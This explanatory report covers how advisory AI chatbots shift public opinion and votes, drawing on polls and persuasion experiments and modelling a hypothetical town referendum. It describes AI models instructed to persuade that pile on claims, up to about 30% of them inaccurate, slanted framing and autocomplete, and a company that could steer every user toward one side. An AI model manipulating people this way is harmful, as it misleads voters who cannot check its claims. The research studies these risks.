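# How advisory AI systems influence public opinion and collective decisions over time

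## What is soft influence, and how can an adviser without authority have it?

An advisory AI system answers questions, explains things or recommends a course of action, but has no power to decide or enforce anything. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are advisory systems when someone asks them about a rash, a tax form or a candidate for mayor. Their answers can still change what a community believes and how it votes.

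Soft influence means changing what people believe or choose without force, threat, payment or legal authority. Human advisers have always had it. If a family doctor tells her patients that she would have the flu vaccine this year, many of them will have it, though she cannot order them to. A health official with formal authority, a recognised right to make decisions that bind others, could require the vaccine for hospital staff. An employer could threaten to dismiss anyone who refuses, and an insurer could offer fifty dollars to anyone who agrees. People who refuse in these cases face a penalty, lose their job or miss out on the fifty dollars, while a patient who ignores the doctor loses only whatever good the vaccine would have done.

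Some advisers also have some formal authority. A doctor advises patients, but she also signs sick notes and decides who gets a prescription. A newspaper columnist is a clearer case of influence without authority, since she has no power over readers who disagree with her, yet local politicians may worry about what she writes. An AI system is no longer only an adviser once a government agency lets its output determine who receives a benefit.

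Soft influence can be strong, and it can be harmful. A lie can influence people without force or payment, so calling an influence soft doesn't settle whether it is legitimate or manipulative. An adviser can also have soft influence without intending to. If a doctor mentions in passing that she has stopped eating at a certain restaurant, the restaurant may lose customers.

### Three channels

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, residents will vote on whether to close the main street to cars. Shopkeepers fear losing trade, parents like the idea of safer crossings, and nobody is sure where the buses would go. Most residents can ask the same AI system about the plan. The system has no vote and no seat on the council, but it can affect the result through persuasion, participation and reputation.

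Persuasion is changing someone's mind in conversation. A resident asks whether street closures hurt shops, objects to the answer, gets a reply to her objection, and ends up less sure than when she began. People already have such conversations with AI systems about elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote and offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Other users get a specific recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted her vote for mayor of Los Angeles to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council.

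A conversation can also persuade someone by moving him further in the direction he was already leaning. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbot users may come away more confident without having learned much about the world.

Participation means contributing to a shared debate, as when the system drafts a resident's letter to the local paper or summarizes three hundred comments on the council's website for people who would never read them all. This affects which arguments circulate, even among residents who have never opened the app. Some of the voters NPR spoke to had gone further and used chatbots to build tools that help other people look up their ballots.

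An adviser has a reputation when people believe it because of its past answers. A resident who got sound advice about her boiler and her tax return may accept an estimate of next year's traffic without checking it. Only 20% of the 1,036 American adults polled for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Yet in a poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, reported in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, 59% of voters who already use AI for political information said they trust what it tells them. Trust was much lower among voters who don't use it. The poll doesn't show why, since good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust AI may also be more likely to start using it.

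### Where the answers come from

These systems are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and write replies by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. After this initial training, the developer adjusts the model further in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that present several views of a disputed question. The developer also writes a system prompt, which contains default instructions that the model receives along with the user's question and that the user usually does not see.

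A company can change how a system handles politics in both places. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that companies make such choices, deliberately or not, and disclose changes to system prompts inconsistently. No doctor or columnist is in quite this position. If a developer rewrites one paragraph of a system prompt tonight, every resident who asks about the main street tomorrow may get a different sort of answer.

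People who ask the same adviser the same question may still get different answers. Models have some randomness built in, and several now store facts about each user and draw on them later. Metaxa and Engler found that a researcher has to repeat a question fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable picture of how a model answers it. Many systems also search the web before replying, so outsiders can influence their answers by publishing pages. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns now write pages specifically for chatbots to find and repeat.

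### How an answer reaches people who never asked

The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave the classic account of second-hand influence in *Personal Influence* (1955). Lazarsfeld had earlier studied voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential election and noticed that they often credited other people, rather than radio or newspapers, with affecting their choice. For the book, his team interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and asked whose advice had mattered to them. Katz and Lazarsfeld used the findings to describe a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to people who follow a subject closely, whom they called opinion leaders, and then to people who follow it less. Opinion leaders came from every social level and were not mainly local dignitaries. A woman whose friends consulted her about films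 might have no influence on their politics.

An AI system can replace the newspaper in the first step, but the second step, conversation between people, still looks much as it did. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research poll in which 62% of registered voters said they were likely to learn about candidates through discussions with friends, family or colleagues. Some people use chatbots to prepare for such conversations. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 8% of American adults said they use chatbots to gather information for winning an argument with someone else.

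Suppose one in ten of the town's residents asks the AI about the main street, and each tells the answer to three others who haven't asked. If no one hears it twice, the answer has reached 4,000 people, 3,000 of them through a neighbour. Those 3,000 may not know it came from an AI, and a poll on chatbot use would not count them.

An opinion leader who dislikes a chatbot's answer can drop it or argue against it, so the second step may weaken an influence as well as spread it. Mistakes may also be harder to correct than they were in 1955. Anyone in Decatur who doubted a friend's account of a newspaper article could find the article, but a chatbot's answer is usually in one person's private history, and asking again may produce a different answer.

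### How many people ask

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February. When asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% answered yes. Use is concentrated in ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, compared with 24% for Gemini, the next most popular. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. (NPR mistakenly gives the 42% as a share of chatbot users. The share among users is 86%.) In a separate question, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so much of the exposure to AI is among people who never set out to consult it.

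How many people get news from chatbots depends on how often they must do so to be counted. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that in July, 4% of adults got news from chatbots often, 15% sometimes, 20% rarely and 61% never. Counting only those who answered "often" gives 4%, while counting everyone who ever does gives 39%. Gallup's May polling, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), found similar results, with 7% relying on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount" and 57% not using it for news at all. Use is low but growing, with AP-NORC putting chatbot use for news at 6% in 2024 and 11% this summer.

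On politics and elections the polls are further apart.

| Poll (2026) | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February poll of US voters, cited by Metaxa and Engler | How likely they were to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% very or somewhat likely |
| March poll of Americans, cited by Metaxa and Engler | Whether they had used AI to understand politics | 39% at least rarely |
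| Verasight, March, 1,000 adults | Their reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, with "I never use chatbots" for this as one option | 56% never |
| Caucus AI, May, 1,892 registered voters | How likely they were to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates running in 2026 | 15% very or somewhat likely |
| Anchor Change, May, voters | Whether they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
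| Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), October, 5,273 adults | Whether they are using AI chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections | 8% |

Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions. Verasight's question assumes that people use the models unless they opt out, so it probably counts anyone who once checked a rumour. But the February and May polls used nearly the same question about candidates and got 39% and 15%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. The samples probably differ. Change Research, for example, recruited its respondents through online advertisements and text messages. The October figure deserves the most weight for elections, because Pew had the largest sample and asked people shortly before the vote what they were doing, not what they expected to do. There is also little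 sign of a surge in political use. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* (2025), which used a differently worded question, had already found in September 2025 that 53% never used the models for politics.

British figures are higher. Metaxa and Engler cite a finding that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election. Anchor Change, citing the think tank Demos, says one in five UK adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service for election information this year. The second figure includes AI search, so we can't measure growth by comparing the two.

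Most Americans who ask AI about elections want information. Of the 8% of adults who do so, according to Pew Research Center, 76% look up where candidates stand and 71% check things they have heard elsewhere, while 40%, or about 3% of all adults, want suggestions on how to vote. In a Verasight survey, 63% said they were not comfortable with "using an AI chatbot to help you decide which candidate to vote for". An AI adviser is therefore more likely to influence elections by shaping what people believe to be the facts than by recommending how to vote.

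A vote on a main street might draw more questions than a Senate race, since several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for minor contests that the press barely covers. Even at Pew's 8%, 800 people would ask the AI, assuming for simplicity that all 10,000 townspeople vote. If the town would otherwise have split 5,100 to 4,900, then 101 of those 800, or about one in eight, would have to switch to the losing side to reverse the result. That is more likely if they all have the same adviser than if each has a different one.

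### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

No poll of users can show whether one in eight is realistic. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the conversation. Comparing people who ask with people who don't doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups already differ in other ways. The people who ask are younger, for example.

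Researchers get around the problem with a randomised experiment. Say they recruit 2,000 people, and each rates agreement with "The town should close its main street to cars" from 0 to 100. A computer picks half of them at random to discuss the closure with an AI that argues for it. The other half, the control group, talk to the same AI about something unrelated, such as cooking. Then everybody rates the statement again. Because chance alone decided who went where, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation, and the persuasive effect is

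effect = average rating in the AI group − average rating in the control group.

If the treatment and control groups both start at 50 and finish at 54 and 51 respectively, the effect is 3 points. The control group's one-point rise happened without the treatment, perhaps because people think harder about a question the second time. Retention is the share of the effect that remains later. If the gap between the groups is 1 point after a month, retention is one third.

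Detecting a small effect requires a large sample, because ratings on a divisive question vary a great deal from person to person. With a typical spread (a standard deviation) of 30 points and 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 2.6 points either way, so an effect of 3 points would barely stand out from noise. Researchers can narrow the margin by recruiting more people or by taking each person's first rating into account.

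An average shift of 3 points could also mean that everyone moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move. In a referendum, only people who switch sides affect the result, so there is no fixed rate for converting points on the scale into votes. The participants in the experiment were also assigned a conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them, while a resident of the town is more likely to ask a plain question about parking and read only the first answer.

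## How far does a conversation with an AI move a person's opinion, and how much of the change lasts?

An AI instructed to persuade can shift the average opinion of the people it talks to by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, but most of that shift disappears within months. Both findings come from experiments in which researchers chose the political issue, told the AI which side to argue and paid people to take part. An AI without such instructions may have a smaller or different effect.

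### What makes an AI more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 participants by the paper's original count. Between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a set of political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statements again. The 707 issues included healthcare, tax and immigration, and the positions were balanced between left and right. Participants earned their full fee after two exchanges but continued for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points toward the AI's side, averaged across versions of the experiment. People who had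 disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

Much of this effect doesn't depend on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that participants who only read a 200-word argument moved 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points if GPT-4.5 did. Talking to the models added about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain in the United States from interaction or from tailoring a message to its reader. The two results may be compatible, because detecting a difference of 3 points takes a large sample.

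The British experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Models trained with ten times the computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving a model information about the user, such as age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.4 points. Post-training could matter more than either. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the researchers estimate a developer would gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

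The team also trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the model in the conversation drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign agency could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a leading AI company.

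The model's instructions also made a difference. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, the highest of the eight strategies the researchers tried, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than that plain instruction. These were moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic conversation about personal experience.

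To find out why facts were persuasive, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure called claim density. For example, "Takings rose by 8% after the last street closure" is checkable, but "a quieter street would be lovely" is not. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across everything the researchers tried.

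Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. An AI model with web search judged 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings on a subset were close to those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points. Each conversation would contain 22 claims, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

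The false claims don't seem to be what changes people's minds. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of the paper, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model makes false claims because it runs out of solid facts on a subject and keeps going.

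### Candidates in three elections

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

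Americans who talked to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to one that argued for Donald Trump. Those who talked to the pro-Trump AI were 2.2 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. The gaps were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Each of these figures compares people who heard opposite arguments, so it combines the effects of both AIs. Harris gained 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it among people who talked to the AI that argued for her, and Carney gained 5.0 among those who talked to the AI that argued for him. The American effects may have been smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump.

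The American AIs also made people more inclined to vote for a candidate they already supported. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher after talking to the AI for Harris than after talking to the AI for Trump, while Trump supporters rated theirs higher after talking to the AI for Trump. These ratings had little room to rise, since at least half of each group had said at the start that they were 100% certain to vote.

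In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence. This instruction cut Poilievre's gain in Canada from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no clear difference to the stated vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so the results on vote choice only partly support the idea that the AIs persuade people by using facts.

The AI arguing for Trump made many more inaccurate statements than the AI arguing for Harris, but the second also made mistakes. For example, it told one voter that Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped before the 2024 campaign. Another AI model rated the accuracy of these statements. To check whether that model was biased, the researchers showed 80 of its ratings to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one.

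### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point change is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by live text chat, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on information. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

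| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Three hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
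| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions of four hours | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts | About 13 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

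As part of their coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which was within the margin of error.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

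These were text conversations between strangers, which favour a fast writer. Canvassers normally work face to face, and a resident deciding about the main street may give more weight to two sentences from a neighbour who runs a shop there than to anything a stranger types. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder for an AI to be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

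### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's advantage seems to start with its speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI could therefore fit more information into the same number of turns, and a conversation with it contained about 37 checkable claims. Coaching had raised the debaters' claim density by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five.

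To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily to keep its messages about as long as a debater's. With these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. Its conversations had as many turns as before, so people leaving early can't explain the drop.

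Participants' ratings of their chat partner fit the explanation and suggest that the restriction mainly made the AI less informative. People who talked to the slowed AI rated the strength of its arguments and the amount they had learned about 12 points lower than people who talked to the fast one. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found it more human.

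Claim density also explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and AIs. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The slowed AI differed from the fast one in speed and length as well as in the number of claims. Even when slowed, it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item, and a stream of long messages may leave them little time to think of objections.

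Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

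That isn't surprising, because a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is too short to check 37 claims. If an AI tells a resident that trade grew in 14 of 20 towns that closed their main streets, she can't tell from the sentence whether anyone counted. She could look up one such figure, but probably not all of them. The accuracy of a persuasive AI therefore depends mostly on the people who train it and write its instructions.

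### What remains after weeks and months

Hackenburg and colleagues found that one month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 British experiments, people still showed 36% of the original effect in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Lin and colleagues went back to their American participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained.

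The American estimate is less reliable than it looks, because it is based on how much of each person's immediate change remained at the later survey. Ratings vary partly by chance. If someone's first rating was a few points too low because she clicked carelessly, both later ratings will probably be higher, and the difference will look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but this removes only part of the problem. A simple comparison between the people who had talked to the two opposing AIs suggested that 26% of the effect remained, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

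*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that more of the effect lasted. In an experiment with 5,198 people, a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that increase (57%) remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was about as persuasive at both times. Whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a human made no difference, so telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them.

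The conversation immediately raised support for that policy by about 13 percentage points. In the town vote about the main street, 12.6% of the people who consult the AI would have to switch sides to reverse the result. An AI told to argue for the losing side could just barely achieve that if its effect were as large, every user had the full conversation, and they all voted the same day. If they voted five weeks later, it would probably change too few votes.

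In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of these, 2,782 rated the same policies again, between five and ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The people who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the original experiments, but not for this follow-up.

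| Study | Time since conversation | Share of the AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | 34% by following individuals, 26% by comparing groups |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Median of ten months | 14% |

Ten months is long enough to show something about how persuasion fades. Suppose that the effect halved every month. After ten months the share left would be

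0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a hundredth of a point. The researchers found that 14% of the effect remained, and even the bottom of their margin of error is about 3%, so part of the change must fade much more slowly than the rest. If 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten, the effect shrinks by 60% in the first month and then by only about 11% of what remains each month after that.

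The exact rates are uncertain because that calculation combines different studies. The 2025 figure comes from GPT-4o and the 2026 figure from a mix of newer models. The instructions and issues also differed, and nobody asked the 2026 participants for their opinions at the one-month mark. Still, the long follow-up makes it unlikely that people were only being polite to the researchers, since few would keep that up for most of a year.

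### If the conversations repeat

A shift of 2 points after ten months is small, but people who consult an adviser usually come back. Suppose a resident has one conversation a month about the main street, each adds 3 points to her support for closing it, and 40% of whatever shift she has survives until the next conversation. After the first conversation she is 3 points above where she started. A month later 1.2 points are left, and the second conversation takes her to 4.2. The third takes her to about 4.7. The growth stops when each month's loss equals the 3 points that the next conversation adds. If *x* is the shift just after a conversation, this happens when

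*x* = 3 + 0.4*x*, so *x* = 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5.

If she talks to the AI every month, her shift toward its side would eventually level off at 5 points just after each conversation and about 2 points just before the next. Her opinion would not return to where it started as long as the monthly conversations continued.

The sum assumes that the AI pushes in the same direction every time and that the fifth conversation is as persuasive as the first. The second assumption is doubtful. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially relatively opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those relatively favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. The sum also leaves out other people's influence. If the resident's brother argues against the closure every month and is equally persuasive, the two influences may roughly cancel.

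The sum could be too low because it assumes that the whole shift fades at the same rate, and the ten-month figures suggest that it doesn't. If 14% of each conversation's effect lasted all year and the rest faded fast enough to leave 40% of the whole effect after one month, twelve monthly conversations would add up to a shift of almost 9 points, and the shift would still be growing.

A few studies have followed people over several weeks, but they don't test either version of the sum. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 124 people three times. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from fixed moral rules, and the other from whatever would do the most good overall. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

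Right after the discussion, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to good consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so 59% and 74% remained. These are large effects, but each person had exchanged about 49 messages with the AI, and the final test repeated the dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so it is hard to tell how far each version moved people from where they would otherwise have been. People took three surveys but had only one session with the AI, so the results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

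*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with about 50 people, whose moral judgments moved in the direction a chatbot had argued for. The effect was no smaller two weeks later, but with so few people it was only just distinguishable from zero.

*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of over 30,000 turns of conversation between people and AI systems, may be more useful for this question. It includes a measure of persuasion for every session, so researchers can look for changes from one session to the next. A direct test would randomly assign some people to a single conversation and others to one a month for six months, then compare their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

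### Would voters have these conversations?

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for their time, but voters have other things to do. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: a person receives a message, then accepts or rejects it. Experiments with paid participants skip the first step, so a chatbot that moves participants by 13 points would still have no effect on a voter who closes the window after one line.

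In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements persuaded people about as well as the chatbot, and slightly better on one of the two measures. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, describe the effects they found on candidate preference as larger than those typical of video advertising. Chen and colleagues then used simulations to include the cost of getting voters to watch or chat, and estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

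At those prices, persuading the 101 voters who could reverse the town's decision would cost about $4,800 to $7,500 with a chatbot and $10,100 without one. A large campaign may not get this moderate saving, because large numbers of voters may refuse to chat with a political bot, whereas an advertiser can buy more airtime whenever it has the money. Chen and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, though they expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

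Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid survey, and that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. In their 2025 experiments, participants kept talking for several turns after they had earned their fee, which counts slightly against the objection. But these people had signed up for a survey and were perhaps more patient than most.

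The objection has less force when people start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them to discuss politics. A campaign has to pay for voters' attention, but a chatbot company already has its users' attention. If it told its system to argue for one side, it could reach all of them at almost no extra cost. Campaigns reportedly also use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, but they still have to get voters to reply.

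People who choose to use a chatbot can also stop whenever they like, perhaps long before it has made 37 claims. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the chatbot has no instructions to persuade them.

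## Does an AI that is not trying to persuade still shift opinion, and in which direction?

Ordinary conversations with chatbots change people's opinions, but by less than conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade. In the largest experiment on this, people's support for policies tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Six different chatbots had similar effects, but their users' opinions did not move closer together. Researchers and commentators still disagree about whether chatbots pull people toward expert opinion or toward what they already believed. The answer may depend on what people ask and how much the chatbot knows about them.

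### How a plain answer can shift an opinion

Suppose a resident asks what happens to shops when a town closes its main street to cars. Nobody has told the AI to take a side, but it still has to choose which facts to include. It may mention two towns where takings rose and skip a third where a department store closed. It also has to frame those facts, and could describe the same closure as "giving the street back to pedestrians" or "banning drivers". If the resident wants help with a letter to the council, she may keep the wording the AI suggests. It may also leave out something important, such as what happens to the buses, because she asked only about shops.

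These choices may not matter much in a single answer, but if the AI makes them the same way for most people who ask, they amount to a systematic slant toward one side.

Readers are unlikely to notice what an answer leaves out. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes two ways such omissions can distort history. Because language models learn statistical patterns, the most common account of an event is likely to crowd out minority accounts, and more so as developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Developers also train models to avoid offensive content, which can make them refuse questions about subjects such as historical violence. Both points follow from how developers build the models, and neither shows how much readers' opinions change.

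### Accurate summaries with different framing

Framing is easier to test, because researchers can keep the facts accurate and change how a text presents them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

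Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher but given no political instructions. Two other groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

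| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative |

A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so a difference of 0.10 corresponds to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 0.21 to about 5. The larger difference is not far below the 6.1 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for a short GPT-4o argument that openly took a side, although they compared their readers with a control group rather than with Wikipedia readers.

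The result for the summaries without political instructions is the most relevant to ordinary use but also the least certain. It was statistically significant across all participants, but Shu and colleagues found no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Smaller groups give less certain results, which could explain this, but in a further analysis they also found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

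The experiment also can't show which text was neutral. If Wikipedia's account of the strike leans slightly to the right, a balanced summary would look liberal by comparison.

Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He believes the summaries influenced readers because few people know much about these events, and that a summary of the September 11 attacks probably would not have. If he is right, an AI has more influence over the vote on the main street than over a long-running national debate. Karell also said that small effects might accumulate as people keep using a chatbot.

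### Words suggested while someone writes

Some AI writing tools suggest the rest of a sentence as the user types. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether such suggestions change the writer's opinion. About 2,500 people wrote about contested issues with help from an AI the researchers had slanted. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the AI leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also lists standardized testing in schools among the issues.

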